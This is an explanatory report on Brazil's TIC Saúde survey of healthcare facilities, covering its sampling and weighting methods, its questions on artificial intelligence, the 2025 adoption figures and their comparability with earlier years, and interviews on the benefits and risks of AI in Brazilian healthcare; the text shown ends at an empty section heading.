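# The ICT in Health Survey (TIC Saúde) and AI in Brazilian Healthcare Facilities

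## How the survey is carried out and what it asks about AI

ICT in Health (TIC Saúde in Portuguese) is a national survey of how Brazilian clinics, hospitals and diagnostic services use information and communication technologies. The research centre Cetic.br has run it since 2013. It covers computers and Internet connections, electronic patient records, telehealth, data security and, since 2021, artificial intelligence. The twelfth edition, for 2025, found that 18% of healthcare facilities used AI. Cetic.br (2026) announced this result on 12 May 2026.

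Cetic.br is a department of NIC.br, the non-profit that manages Brazil's .br Internet domain. NIC.br carries out the decisions of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), whose members come from government, companies, civil society and academia. Fees for .br addresses pay for the research, according to *ICT in Health* (2026), Cetic.br's book-length report on the 2025 edition. The Ministry of Health and several international organisations support the survey. One of them, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also supplied the survey's model, a guide to measuring information and communication technologies in the health sector that is meant to let countries collect comparable data.

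The survey's eighth edition, in 2021, was the first to include AI. Cetic.br's fieldwork report, *Relatório de Coleta de Dados TIC Saúde 2021*, lists a new module on new technologies, with a question on whether the facility had used AI, blockchain or robotics in the previous twelve months. At first, only facilities with their own IT department received these questions, according to Cetic.br's November 2021 press release, *The use of digital technologies advances in Brazilian healthcare establishments*.

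### Which facilities count

*COVID-19 in Brazil* (Morales, Guedes and colleagues, 2021) describes Brazil's universal public health system, the SUS (Sistema Único de Saúde, or Unified Health System), as the main source of care for 75% of the population. Cetic.br classes a facility as public if the federal government, a state or a municipality administers it, and as private otherwise, whether or not it makes a profit. The classification doesn't depend on who pays for the patient's care.

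Cetic.br also sorts facilities into four types. Outpatient facilities have no beds. Inpatient facilities are split into two types, those with up to 50 beds and those with more than 50, here called large hospitals. Diagnostic and therapy services (SADT), such as laboratories, also have no beds and provide only tests or complementary treatment. A bed counts only if a patient can stay in it for at least 24 hours, so a day hospital is not an inpatient facility. Cetic.br reports separately on primary health units, local units that give basic care, usually under a municipality. A primary health unit without beds is also an outpatient facility, so the columns for these two groups in Cetic.br's charts overlap.

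The sample comes from the National Registry of Healthcare Facilities (CNES), which the Ministry of Health's informatics department keeps. To qualify, a facility needs a company registration number (its own or that of a parent body), premises used only for healthcare, and at least one doctor or nurse. A diagnostic and therapeutic support service (SADT) needs only one employee of any kind. These rules exclude isolated doctors' and dentists' offices, pharmacies, home care, mobile units, temporary field facilities, and the health secretariats that run the health system. Cetic.br counted about 109,000 eligible facilities in 2021, including about 40,600 primary health units.

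The survey leaves out doctors who practise alone. Its percentages are shares of facilities, not of patients or staff, so a village health post and a hospital with 600 beds each count as one.

### Sample and interviews

Cetic.br groups the facilities in the registry into strata by state, public or private status, and type, then selects facilities at random within each stratum. The 26 states and the Federal District, two statuses and five types (primary health units are a separate type here) allow up to 270 strata, though not every combination occurs.

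If each state's sample were proportional to its number of facilities, the small states would have too few interviews to report on. Cetic.br therefore allocates by the square root of size. A group four times as large as another gets twice the sample, and a group a hundred times as large gets ten times the sample. Cetic.br does this once for the states and once for the combinations of type and status. It then applies iterative proportional fitting, an algorithm that adjusts the cells of the resulting table back and forth until the row totals and the column totals both come out as planned. Every stratum gets at least three facilities, if it has that many. For 2025 the plan came to 15,750 facilities, with 1,258 in São Paulo and 141 in Amapá, a small Amazonian state. (The same chapter also prints a formula for a strictly proportional sample, which is hard to square with the rest of the account.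 Little hangs on it, because the weights undo whatever allocation Cetic.br used.)

Between February and November 2025, 82 interviewers telephoned the sampled facilities and interviewed one manager at each for about 37 minutes. Managers who asked for a web version or refused a telephone interview could complete the questionnaire online. Interviewers first sought the IT manager, then the facility's main manager and, if they could interview neither, another manager who knew the facility as a whole. Respondents had to hold a management, coordination or supervisory post, according to Cetic.br's *Relatório de Coleta de Dados TIC Saúde 2025*.

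Only 24% of facilities had an IT department in 2025, so in most of them the person interviewed by phone was probably not an IT specialist. Cetic.br's *TIC Saúde 2025* managers' questionnaire lists owner, clinical director and head of nursing among the job titles interviewers can tick.

Cetic.br gives doctors and nurses a separate questionnaire, but only in alternate editions. Since 2021 it has planned to survey a large sample of facilities one year, then a smaller sample the next year along with interviews of professionals. Cetic.br's *TIC Saúde* (2025), the report on the 2024 edition, draws on responses from 2,057 managers and about 2,020 doctors and nurses. The previous round with professionals was in 2022. Cetic.br interviewed no professionals in 2025, so all AI figures for that year come from managers.

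### Weights and missing answers

Facilities in different strata have different chances of selection, so a raw percentage of the interviews would not reliably describe facilities as a whole. Cetic.br therefore gives each facility a weight, which is the number of facilities it represents. Suppose a stratum has 1,000 facilities and Cetic.br samples 100 of them. Each sampled facility has a weight of 1,000 / 100 = 10. If only 20 of them answer, each represents five sampled facilities, so its weight rises to 10 × 100 / 20 = 50 and the 20 weights still add up to 1,000. If 6 of the 20 managers report using AI, the estimate is 6 × 50 = 300 facilities, or 30% of the stratum.

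This correction doesn't work in a stratum where no facility answers. In 2021, during the pandemic, there were 19 such strata, including public hospitals with more than 50 beds in the northeastern state of Maranhão. When many strata have no responses, Cetic.br uses a logistic model to predict each facility's probability of answering. Cetic.br explained in 2025 that the predictors come mostly from the registry and include region, facility type, number of employees and whether contact details are on file. It divides the basic weight by the predicted probability, so a facility with a probability of one in five has its weight multiplied by five. Cetic.br gives details of the model in the fieldwork report for any year in which the model is needed. The 2025 report contains none, which suggests that the simple correction was enough.

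Calibration is the last step. Suppose, in another invented example, that the weights imply 52,000 public facilities where the registry lists 50,000. Cetic.br scales the public weights down to match, does the same for the next characteristic, and repeats the process until all the totals agree with the registry. Whether the registry records Internet access and whether the facility belongs to EBSERH, the federal company that runs university hospitals, are two characteristics used in calibration but not in defining the strata. If connected facilities answer the phone more often than unconnected ones, calibration removes their extra influence, which is useful for a question about AI.

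In 2025 interviewers completed 3,270 of the 15,750 planned interviews, or 21%, with no difference between public and private facilities. The rate had been 27% in 2024 and 8% in 2021. More interviews were lost to failed contact than to refusal. In 8,093 cases, just over half the planned sample, interviewers never reached anyone who could represent the facility. The table gives response rates from Cetic.br. Its last column, one divided by the response rate, shows roughly how much non-response inflates the weight of the facilities that answered.

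| Group | Planned sample | Response rate | Approximate increase in weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All facilities | 15,750 | 21% | 4.8 times |
| Outpatient | 10,865 | 19% | 5.3 times |
| Inpatient, up to 50 beds | 1,421 | 27% | 3.7 times |
| Large hospitals | 1,028 | 36% | 2.8 times |
| SADT | 2,436 | 18% | 5.6 times |
| Maranhão | 820 | 5% | 20 times |
| Paraná | 688 | 39% | 2.6 times |

Weighting handles the differences between these groups well. Large hospitals responded twice as often as SADT, so without weights their answers would have too much influence on every national figure.

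Weighting within a stratum works only if the facilities that responded resemble those that did not. In the invented stratum above, 6 of the 20 respondents use AI. If the 80 nonrespondents are short of staff and only 8 of them use AI, then 14 of the 100 sampled facilities use it, or 14%, but the published estimate would still be 30%. Calibration could correct this only to the extent that the nonrespondents also differed from the respondents in something the registry records.

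With a response rate of 21%, the results could be considerably biased, although the rate alone does not prove that they are. Estimates for single states need particular care because some rest on few interviews. Five per cent of Maranhão's planned sample is about 40 interviews, compared with roughly 270 in Paraná, and those 40 have to represent public and private facilities of every type.

Cetic.br publishes a margin of error with each estimate, at 95% confidence (1.96 times the standard error). The margin accounts for sampling error, but not for errors that arise when facilities that don't respond differ from those that do, or when managers answer incorrectly.

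### The AI questions

The questions on AI are numbered H3 to H6. In 2025, interviewers asked H3 of every facility with a desktop computer, laptop or tablet, whether or not it had an IT department.

In question H3, interviewers read out four technologies and ask whether the facility used each one in the last twelve months: blockchain, artificial intelligence, robotics and the Internet of Things (connected devices such as sensors). The manager answers yes or no, and interviewers record "don't know" only if the manager volunteers it. Cetic.br supplies examples for robotics and the Internet of Things, including surgical automation and smartwatches, but the questionnaire has no examples or definition of AI. Managers must decide for themselves whether to count software that flags suspicious X-rays, a dictation tool, or a receptionist's use of ChatGPT to word letters. A single trial during the twelve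 months counts the same as daily use. The headline figure for AI is the share of managers who answer yes to this item.

Those who say yes go on to H4, about the kind of AI that the facility used over the same period. It has six items:

- A: text mining and analysis of written or spoken language
- B: speech recognition
- C: recognition and processing of signals and images
- D: machine learning for prediction, data analysis and generative AI
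- E: workflow automation
- F: use of tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini

Items D and F both include generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Cetic.br added the chatbot item in 2024 and named generative AI in the list in 2025. A clinic that uses only ChatGPT could reasonably answer yes to F alone or to both items. A clinic might also answer yes to D because it uses a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. Item F is therefore the better measure of chatbot use, and D can't be used to count either predictive or generative AI. Item C has a smaller problem, which is that its full wording refers to identifying "objects or people". This fits a security camera better than a chest scan, so the manager of an imaging clinic could be unsure how to answer.

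H5, also asked only of facilities that use AI, covers seven purposes for using it: medication dosage, diagnosis, organising clinical and administrative processes, more efficient treatment, logistics, digital security, and staff management or recruitment. The question is in the present tense, without the twelve-month limit. "Organising clinical and administrative processes" is very broad and could include both managing a queue of urgent patients and drawing up a cleaning rota.

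Managers can say yes to more than one item in H4 and in H5, so the shares for each question add up to more than 100%. The answers to the two questions aren't linked, so a hospital that reports ChatGPT in H4 and diagnosis in H5 doesn't necessarily use ChatGPT for diagnosis.

H6 is about reasons for not using AI, and only managers who answered no in H3 get it. The reasons on offer are:

- high costs
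- a lack of trained people
- incompatible equipment or systems
- poor or unavailable data
- worries about privacy and data protection
- other priorities
- no need or interest
- ethical or legal issues (new in 2025)
- any other reason, in the manager's own words

A manager who does not know whether the facility uses AI skips H4, H5 and H6. Only non-users answer H6, which asks about obstacles to using AI, so facilities that already use AI cannot report what stops them from using it more. For example, a hospital that screens job applicants with AI but does not use it with patients because of privacy concerns cannot report those concerns. The obstacles that non-users report may be quite different from those that users encounter.

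None of the four AI questions covers how many people use the tools, how often they use them, or whether anyone has tested them on the facility's own patients. Cetic.br follows up an earlier question in the same module, on Big Data, by asking whether staff or outside suppliers did the work, but it doesn't ask this about AI.

### What a manager may not know

One person answers for the whole facility, and that person's knowledge can be limited. In 2025, 53% of managers of primary health units could not state the speed of their contracted Internet connection. Cetic.br suggests this is because health secretariats generally sign these contracts, rather than the units. Managers may well have similar gaps in their knowledge of AI. In 75% of primary health units, a provider hired by the secretariat looks after IT, and if that provider switches on an AI function in the records system, the manager may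 never hear of it. In a large hospital, the manager may know every system under contract but not what the radiology department is trying out.

Chatbot use is even harder to track, because staff can use chatbots on their own phones without anyone's permission. In 2024, when Cetic.br interviewed both groups, 17% of doctors and 16% of nurses used generative AI at work, while managers reported AI of any kind in 4% of facilities. The first two figures count professionals and the third counts facilities, so a hospital with 300 doctors counts only once in the third. The managers' question also still went only to facilities with an IT department in 2024. The comparison in Cetic.br's report shows that a fair number of professionals were using these tools, but it doesn't show how many of their managers knew.

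H3 is about whether "this healthcare facility" used AI, so even well-informed managers could reasonably disagree on how to answer if two nurses draft notes with ChatGPT on their own initiative. A manager may also wrongly answer yes after taking a supplier's word that an ordinary scheduling program contains AI. Undercounting seems more likely than overcounting, because staff can easily use a chatbot without their manager knowing, but the 2025 edition has no interviews with doctors or nurses to check this against. If Cetic.br keeps to its alternating schedule, the 2026 edition will include them.

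## What the AI figures show and how to compare them across years

In the 2025 survey, the latest with published results, 18% of healthcare facilities had used AI in the previous twelve months. The share was 31% among large hospitals and 29% among diagnostic and therapy support services (SADT), so the combined share for outpatient facilities and small hospitals must be below 18%.

In its analysis of the results, Cetic.br gives AI use only for the total and these two types. Breakdowns by region, public or private status and primary health unit are in the tables of indicators on its website. In the same part of the questionnaire, 11% of private facilities reported Big Data analysis, compared with 6% of public ones and 5% of primary health units. Each kind of cloud service was also more common in private facilities. It would be surprising if AI were more common in public facilities, though the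 size of the gap could be quite different.

The website tables also include the margins of error. A rough estimate, which treats the interviews as a simple random sample, is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n the number of interviews. With 3,270 interviews, the margin on the national figure of 18% is about 1.3 percentage points. The response rates imply about 370 interviews with large hospitals and 440 with SADT, which gives margins of about 4.7 and 4.2 points, so the two-point difference between them could easily be due to sampling error. The true margin on the national figure is probably wider than 1.3 points because some facilities carry much larger weights than others. If unequal weights doubled the variance, the margin would be about 1.9 points.

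### Tools and purposes

The next table gives the answers of managers whose facilities used AI. The last column is a conversion to all facilities, explained below.

| Tool or purpose | All AI users | Large hospitals using AI | SADT using AI | Approximate share of all facilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Tools** | | | | |
| Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini | 76% | 85% | 73% | 14% |
| Text mining and language analysis | 52% | 42% | 37% | 9% |
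| Workflow automation | 48% | 56% | 50% | 9% |
| Speech recognition | 26% | 31% | 17% | 5% |
| Signal and image recognition | 17% | 13% | 15% | 3% |
| Machine learning and generative AI | 15% | 19% | 11% | 3% |
| **Purposes** | | | | |
| Organising clinical and administrative processes | 45% | 43% | 37% | 8% |
| Digital security | 36% | 46% | 44% | 6% |
| More efficient treatment | 32% | 27% | 31% | 6% |
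| Logistics | 31% | 23% | 27% | 6% |
| Staff management or recruitment | 27% | 25% | 28% | 5% |
| Diagnosis | 26% | 25% | 30% | 5% |
| Medication dosage | 14% | 13% | 9% | 3% |

(In the English edition of the book, the analysis chapter labels the large-hospital bars in these two charts "up to 50 beds". That is a mistake. The accompanying text and the executive summary give the same numbers for facilities with more than 50 beds.)

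Among facilities that used AI, 26% used it for diagnosis. Only 18% of all facilities used AI, so about 5% of all facilities used it for diagnosis (0.26 × 0.18 = 0.047). Reporting that a quarter of Brazilian facilities diagnose with AI would overstate the share more than fivefold. For a single type of facility, both percentages must come from that type. The same calculation gives about 8% for large hospitals (0.25 × 0.31) and about 9% for SADT (0.30 × 0.29).

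Cetic.br's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Advances in Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), the press release for the 2025 edition, describes AI use as focused mainly on operational tasks. This is broadly right, but clinical use isn't negligible. Three of the reported purposes are clearly clinical: treatment, diagnosis and dosage. The share of AI users with at least one of these purposes is between 32%, if the three groups overlap as much as possible, and 72% (32 + 26 + 14), if they don't overlap at all. That is roughly 6% to 13% of all facilities. Clinical use could be higher still, because the largest category, organising clinical and administrative processes, includes both kinds of work.

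Chatbots are by far the most common tool, reported by 76% of AI users. Only 15% reported "machine learning for prediction, data analysis and generative AI", so at least 61% reported a chatbot but not this item, even though it includes generative AI. Most managers evidently didn't think ChatGPT belonged there. The 15% may therefore be closer to a measure of predictive models than the wording suggests, but I wouldn't rely on that interpretation.

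Cetic.br attributes the high adoption in large hospitals and SADT to complex care, large volumes of clinical data and better infrastructure, and specifically mentions medical imaging systems and digital laboratories. The tools that SADT reported don't fit this explanation well. Among SADT that used AI, 73% reported chatbots and only 15% reported signal or image recognition. 30% used AI for diagnosis, so at least half of those did so without reporting image recognition. Perhaps they used AI on the text of reports, or perhaps managers of imaging clinics were put off by an item about identifying "objects or people". The Big Data figures for SADT also fit the explanation poorly. In large hospitals, Big Data analysis was about as common as AI (30% and 31%), but in SADT it was less than half as common (13% and 29%), so a laboratory evidently doesn't need to analyse large datasets of its own before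 it starts using AI.

Smaller facilities strongly influence the averages. Among facilities that use AI, 52% reported text mining, compared with only 42% of large hospitals and 37% of SADT, so the share must have been above 52% in the remaining group, outpatient facilities and small hospitals. Large hospitals and SADT both reported digital security more often than average, so the remaining group must have reported it less often.

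### Reasons for not using AI

Cetic.br published the reasons of non-users for large hospitals and SADT.

| Reason | Large hospitals not using AI | SADT not using AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Costs seem very high | 63% | 47% |
| Not a priority | 56% | 64% |
| Lack of trained people | 51% | 41% |
| Data unavailable or of poor quality | 51% | 42% |
| Incompatible equipment or systems | 49% | 38% |
| Privacy and data protection | 47% | 50% |
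| No need or interest | 45% | 60% |
| Ethical or legal issues | 32% | 37% |

The English book gives the base of this chart as facilities that used AI. This is another labelling error, because interviewers asked the question only at facilities that did not use it.

Large hospitals mentioned cost more often, while SADT more often saw no need for AI. Both differences are about 15 points, roughly twice what sampling error would explain under the simple approximation. The three-point difference on privacy is well within sampling error. The middle reasons for large hospitals, which range from 51% down to 45%, are also too close to rank reliably.

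These percentages also need converting before anyone applies them to a whole sector. About 69% of large hospitals did not use AI, so those held back by apparent cost were at most 0.63 × 0.69, or 43%, of all large hospitals. The wording is that costs "seem" very high, so a manager can agree without having asked a supplier for a price.

### Did AI use rise from 4% to 18%?

The survey's AI figures for 2024 and 2025 cover different groups of facilities. Until 2024, Cetic.br put the AI questions only to facilities with an IT department. In 2025, it put them to all facilities with computers, which is practically all facilities. Cetic.br made the change because AI was spreading quickly and facilities can now buy it as an outside service without having their own specialists. This change affects the apparent rise from 4% of facilities in 2024, a figure quoted in CERTI's e-book *Aplicações da IA na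 saúde* (2026), to 18% in 2025. Cetic.br's press release reports the change but also speaks of "continuous growth".

The change could account for most of the apparent rise or rather little of it, depending on which facilities the 4% was calculated from. "4% of facilities" most naturally means 4% of all facilities. If so, the total included facilities without an IT department, even though they could never be recorded as users.

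On that reading, the old rule can be applied to 2025, when 24% of facilities had an IT department. If those facilities used AI exactly as often as the others, the old rule would have given 0.24 × 18% = 4.3%, which is no growth. But facilities with IT departments probably use AI more. If they use it twice as often, and r is the rate in the other facilities, then 0.24 × 2r + 0.76 × r = 18%. That makes r 14.5% and the rate with an IT department 29%, so the old rule would have given 0.24 × 29% = 7%. The table also includes the case where they use it three times as often.

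| AI use with an IT department, relative to without | Rate without one | Rate with one | 2025 result under the old rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 18% | 18% | 4.3% |
| Twice as high | 14.5% | 29% | 7.0% |
| Three times as high | 12% | 36% | 8.8% |

The published figures don't show which row is closest. Large hospitals are more than twice as likely as SADT to have an IT department (83% and 37%), yet the two use AI about equally often, so having a department can't be the only factor in AI use. But across these assumptions, the like-for-like rise ranges from nothing to a doubling, far less than the rise from 4% to 18%.

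If the 4% was instead a share of facilities with IT departments, it should be compared with the 2025 rate in such facilities, shown in the third column of the table. That rate is 18% even with equal adoption, and growth was at least fourfold in all three cases. Whether national AI use barely changed or rose sharply therefore depends on the base of the 2024 percentage.

The 4% figure is a doubtful starting point. Some of the doctors and nurses who used generative AI at work in 2024 presumably did so in facilities without an IT department, whose managers had no chance to report it. Some of the AI use first counted in 2025 therefore probably already existed in 2024.

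### Growth in large hospitals

The evidence of growth is better for large hospitals, because most of them have IT departments and so the rule change affected few. Por Dentro de Minas (2025), a regional news site, reports Cetic.br's figures for this group as 5% in 2023 and 16% in 2024, both under the old rule.

In 2025 the figure was 31%, and 17% of large hospitals had no IT department. Under the old rule, the result would have been between 14% (31 − 17), if every hospital without an IT department used AI, and 31%, if none did. If hospitals with and without an IT department used AI at the same rate, it would have been about 26% (0.83 × 31%). It is hard to believe that there was no growth since 2024, because nearly nine in ten large hospitals without an IT department would have had to use AI, compared with about one in five of those with one.

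AI use in large hospitals very probably grew between 2024 and 2025, by about ten percentage points if adoption was equal, though the 2024 figure of 16% is second-hand. If that 16% referred only to large hospitals with IT departments, the 2025 equivalent would still be higher, at between 17% and 37%, or 31% with equal adoption. Sampling error is also unlikely to explain the difference. The 2025 edition included about 370 large hospitals, and a rise from 16% to 26% would exceed the margin of error if the 2024 edition included at least 65 or so.

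### How the microdata could settle it

Cetic.br explains on its website how to get access to the microdata, the answers of individual facilities. In 2025 the question on IT departments and the question on AI went to the same facilities, so an analyst can reproduce the old rule:

1. Treat AI as unused wherever the manager did not report an IT department.
2. Apply the survey weights and calculate AI use as a share of all facilities.
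3. Repeat the calculation with only the facilities that have an IT department as the base.

Doing the same with the 2024 microdata would show which base the 4% was calculated on and replace the scenarios above with two proper comparisons. The analyst should also calculate margins of error that account for the strata and weights, and repeat the analysis for each type of facility. These steps still can't show AI use in 2024 in facilities without an IT department, because those facilities were not asked about it.

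### Changes among AI users

Cetic.br also compares how AI users applied the technology in the two years. The share using chatbots rose from 63% to 76%, and the share using AI to organise processes rose from 32% to 45%. Use for digital security fell from 50% to 36%. Use for treatment rose slightly, from 29% to 32%, as did use for logistics, from 27% to 31%.

The 2024 and 2025 figures are hard to compare because they cover different groups of AI-using facilities. In 2024, all of these facilities had IT departments. In 2025, only about 24% to 39% did, based on the first two rows of the scenario table, so most of them would not have been counted in 2024 even if they had used AI then. New wording is not the problem, because the chatbot item was already in the 2024 questionnaire.

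The newly included AI users could account for the whole rise in chatbot use from 63% to 76%. This would happen if 80% to 84% of them used chatbots and the share among users with IT departments stayed at 63%. That is plausible for small clinics, whose only AI may be ChatGPT. But 85% of large hospitals that used AI had chatbots, and most of those hospitals would have answered under the old rule too, so some of the increase is probably real.

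The fall in digital security looks more like a product of the new rule, and facilities may well not have stopped using AI for security. If users with IT departments had stayed at 50%, a rate of 27% to 32% among the newly included users would be enough to bring the average down to 36%. IT departments do security work, and large hospitals and SADT, which more often have them, were still at 46% and 44%.

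The 2024 percentages also come from few interviews. Four per cent of 2,057 managers is about 80, although the sample probably included more AI users than that because it overrepresents large hospitals. With 80 interviews, the margin of error on a figure near 50% is about 11 points. The changes in chatbots, organising processes and digital security are only a little larger than that, and the increases for treatment and logistics are far too small to indicate real change.

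## What people in Brazilian healthcare said about the benefits and risks of AI

The survey shows how many facilities use AI, but not how the tools fit into daily work or what worries their users. Cetic.br and the research centre Cebrap (Brazilian Center for Analysis and Planning) explored these questions in interviews in late 2023. NIC.br's *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2024) presents the results, along with a literature review by the Cetic.br researcher Rodrigo Brandão and a policy chapter by Glauco Arbix and João Paulo Cândia Veiga of the University of São Paulo. ChatGPT was about a year old at the time of the interviews, so these views may have changed a good deal since.

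### Who took part

The researchers used publications, events, media coverage and recommendations to list 93 people prominent in Brazilian work on AI and health. They wanted leaders, managers or specialists from different organisations, with at least five interviews per group, and interviewed 28 people by video call for about an hour each. Public information about clinicians who used AI was scarce, so the researchers found the five doctors and nurses through other interviewees.

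Cetic.br's press release for the study, *Survey concludes that, despite still nascent use, there is optimism about AI* (2024), summarizes what the first four groups in this table were working on. The last row lists the tools that the doctors and nurses used.

| Group | Interviews | Main AI projects or tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Academia | 6 | Algorithms suited to Brazil's diverse population |
| Companies, including health insurers | 6 | Chatbots and other generative AI, image diagnosis |
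| Government | 5 | Digitising and linking health data |
| Healthcare facilities | 6 | Diagnosis and management |
| Doctors and nurses using AI | 5 | Summaries of patient chats, scan reading, dictation |

A sample like this can reveal uses and problems that a questionnaire would miss, but it can't show how common they are. It also leans towards enthusiasts, because the researchers deliberately left out places with no AI activity, and a nurse recommended by an AI specialist is probably more satisfied with the tools than most nurses. Patients' associations were not interviewed. The optimism in the interviews is therefore weak evidence about Brazilian health workers in general.

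Interviewers began with open questions and later brought up topics from the government's Digital Health Strategy, so the answers show which topics interviewees raised on their own. Without being prompted, most interviewees mentioned the difficulty of linking health data. They mostly discussed risks, ethics and patients' rights only when asked, and some then said the main risk was that Brazil would fall behind.

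### An early stage and a loose label

All groups agreed that AI in Brazilian healthcare was at an early stage. One academic put the country at 2 or 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Some company interviewees thought the gap with richer countries was smaller in health than in other sectors, because regulation and testing slow adoption everywhere.

Interviewees described scattered AI projects, usually run by a few keen people in one hospital or company, that rarely spread further. Companies led the work, often with universities as partners. Government interviewees accepted that the public sector was slower, but one blamed bureaucracy rather than a lack of knowledge. Staff shortages were also a problem, and one public manager had disbanded an AI team and moved its members to more urgent work.

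Many interviewees saw data from the SUS, Brazil's public health system, as the country's great advantage, but they disagreed about how close the data were to being useful. A company interviewee thought the country needed no new data and only had to transform the data it had. A facility interviewee pointed out that mammograms alone can't train a cancer detector, because the developer also needs to know which women had cancer, what type it was and how they fared. That information sits in separate systems, often as free text. The facility interviewee's view is more convincing, since such a model learns by matching images to known outcomes.

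Interviewees considered AI more advanced in management than in clinical care, with radiology as the main exception. Brandão cites a 2020 study of US approvals in which 21 of the 29 products officially described as AI-based were for radiology. This seems to conflict with the 2025 survey, in which few diagnostic services that used AI reported image recognition. Judging from the interviews, one possible explanation is that manufacturers build AI into scanners, for example to produce usable CT images from a lower radiation dose, and managers may see this simply as a better scanner.

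Several interviewees complained that AI had become a fad and that people were applying the name to ordinary automation. One company interviewee said that the field first had to separate AI from advanced statistics, bots and plain automation. The survey leaves managers to decide what counts as AI, so some may include relabelled automation, while stricter managers might exclude a predictive model that most researchers would count.

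Ordinary automation reported as AI could account for only part of the headline figure of 18%. In 2025, 76% of AI-using facilities reported tools such as ChatGPT, which are AI on any reasonable definition. If the other 24% had only ordinary automation, the headline figure would fall by about 4 percentage points (0.24 × 18%), to about 14%. It could fall further if some managers counted simple scripted bots as "tools such as ChatGPT". The figures for particular uses are less reliable, because a clinic with a real chatbot and an ordinary scheduling program could still report AI "workflow automation".

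### Benefits and risks in practice

Brandão's review provides context for the interviewees' examples. He searched the Scopus database in May 2023 for work published since 2019 and selected 21 documents on clinical practice, 5 on running healthcare facilities and 32 on ethics and regulation. He left out tests of individual AI models and most work on a single country or disease. The review is therefore useful for identifying possible problems, but it can't establish whether a given tool works in Brazil. It also has little on management, the area interviewees considered more advanced.

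A hospital radiology professional described queues of up to 60 MRI scans, each of which takes 15 to 20 minutes to analyse. A queue of 60 takes 15 to 20 hours to read, so a stroke patient might have gone home before anyone looked at the scan. AI can flag a suspected brain haemorrhage and alert the doctor to read that scan first, which helps even if each scan takes as long to read as before. The interviewee said that treatment was now much faster, but gave no figures on how patients fared. Brandão cites the cardiologist Eric Topol's warning that accuracy in reading images does not prove clinical benefit. To show clinical benefit, researchers have to follow patients in real clinics.

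**Management.** At one company, AI drafted part of the record for 500 online nursing appointments a day. It used the chat to fill in the patient's symptoms and the objective findings, and the nurse corrected the text and wrote the assessment and plan. Another interviewee described software that detected iodine contrast wasted while staff refilled an injection pump. The hospital used the data to train staff, and losses fell from 10–20 ml per refill to at most 3 ml. This is one of the few measured results in the interviews, though it is unclear how much of the improvement required AI.

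Estimates of wider savings are much less certain. Brandão cites a projection by researchers at Harvard and the consulting firm McKinsey that widespread use of existing AI could save 5% to 10% of health spending in the US, where the health system is very different from Brazil's. He found few cost estimates, and those for developing and installing a system ranged from US$15,000 to US$1 million.

A facility interviewee illustrated the risk of unrepresentative data with a tumour detector that works well for white patients but less well for Black patients. An overall accuracy figure can hide this gap. Suppose 90% of the patients with tumours in a test are white and 10% are Black, and the tool finds 90% of the tumours in white patients but only 60% of those in Black patients. It still finds 87% overall (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 60). The same interviewee worried that if only private providers organised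 their data, the tools would learn how disease appears in wealthier people.

One Brazilian facility was already using a model developed on other populations to predict which diseases its patients might get. Such a model needs to be tested on local patients more than once. Brandão gives the example of a system for predicting acute kidney injury that became less accurate as patterns of disease changed.

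**Overreliance.** One hospital used AI to compare successive brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis and mark new lesions. Doctors were also supposed to compare the images themselves. The interviewee said the tool was so sensitive that if it found no new lesions, the patient almost certainly had none, and that doctors now felt insecure writing a report without it. The doctors' own check can easily become a formality in these conditions. Brandão's review includes this problem, known as automation bias, and warns that having a person approve each result is not a sufficient safeguard.

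Interviewees hoped that AI would bring specialist knowledge to towns with a single doctor. But an academic recalled a municipal health secretary on the outskirts of São Paulo who wanted someone to develop AI tools locally and found that it would cost R$25,000, enough to hire five nurses. Remote areas also contribute less data, so a tool may work worst where doctors most need help. AI could still narrow the gap in access if a central body paid for the tools and tested them in those areas, but the market seems unlikely to do this on its own.

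### What frontline users said

The five frontline users were two nurses who answered patients' messages for a health plan, two radiology professionals, and a former intensive care nurse who taught and researched AI at a university. All reported good experiences. The nurses valued having more time for patients and fewer omissions in their notes, though they still had to interpret audio messages and images themselves.

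The users had limited trust in the AI and agreed that a professional must always review its output. One said that it sometimes "hallucinated", or made things up, but also supplied details that a nurse might forget. Some had received no training because the tool needed only a key press. But when one radiology department switched to a new version of its dictation software, productivity fell for two months, and voice recognition was only getting back to its earlier quality after six. Interviewees also said that doctors would ignore even an excellent tool if it added several clicks to their routine.

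Patients usually did not know that AI was involved. Most of the frontline users saw no need to tell them, because they thought of the tools as internal aids for triage, registration or records. Not telling patients is reasonable for dictation, but triage and scan alerts affect who gets attention first. One user disagreed with the majority and wanted patients to have a say in how the technology works. Some facility interviewees were less inclined to give patients a say, and one said that patients had a duty to provide their data, as long as no one could identify them.

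Frontline users held the professional responsible for any error. Another facility interviewee left the question open, asking whether the AI's developers should answer for its mistakes. The two positions may partly concern different kinds of tools. Brandão reproduces a five-level automation scale in which the clinician is liable at the two lowest levels, liability depends on the case at the third, and the developer is liable at the two highest. The frontline users' tools seem to belong at the low end. Even there, making the doctor solely responsible gives suppliers little reason to fix faults that doctors are supposed to catch.

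Views on regulation varied within groups. Some company interviewees feared that strict rules would slow development, but one preferred a clear but restrictive rule to no rule. Interviewees from government and academia wanted more testing, though one academic complained that people were using the data protection law to block access to data, and another warned that making the law too restrictive would hinder testing.

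### Policy proposals

Arbix and Veiga want AI to support a wider reform of the SUS, starting with better access to public and private services, especially for the most vulnerable. They argue that AI should work with doctors and not replace them, and that medical ethics must adapt to digital care. For responsible use they turn to 2021 guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO):

- people keep control of medical decisions
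- developers monitor their systems and publish information about them
- health services train their staff
- training data cover different nationalities, genders and ethnicities
- evaluation and improvement continue while the system is in use

Some of their recommendations draw on a 2022 proposal organised by SindHosp, which represents private hospitals, clinics and laboratories in São Paulo state.

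Telehealth is central to their case. They cite more than 30 million remote consultations in 2023, compared with 11 million from 2020 through 2022, and argue that these services increasingly depend on AI. The figures show rapid growth in remote care, but they don't show how many consultations involved AI or whether poorer patients gained the most.

Brandão compares the WHO guidance with Brazil's Digital Health Strategy for 2020–2028. He thinks the strategy's plans for linking health records are a good basis for AI, but suggests adding federated learning, in which hospitals run the same model on their own data and compare results without pooling patient records. He also sees a need for more computing power, an agreed way to report accuracy, and a role for professionals and citizens in evaluating AI.

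### A public-sector example

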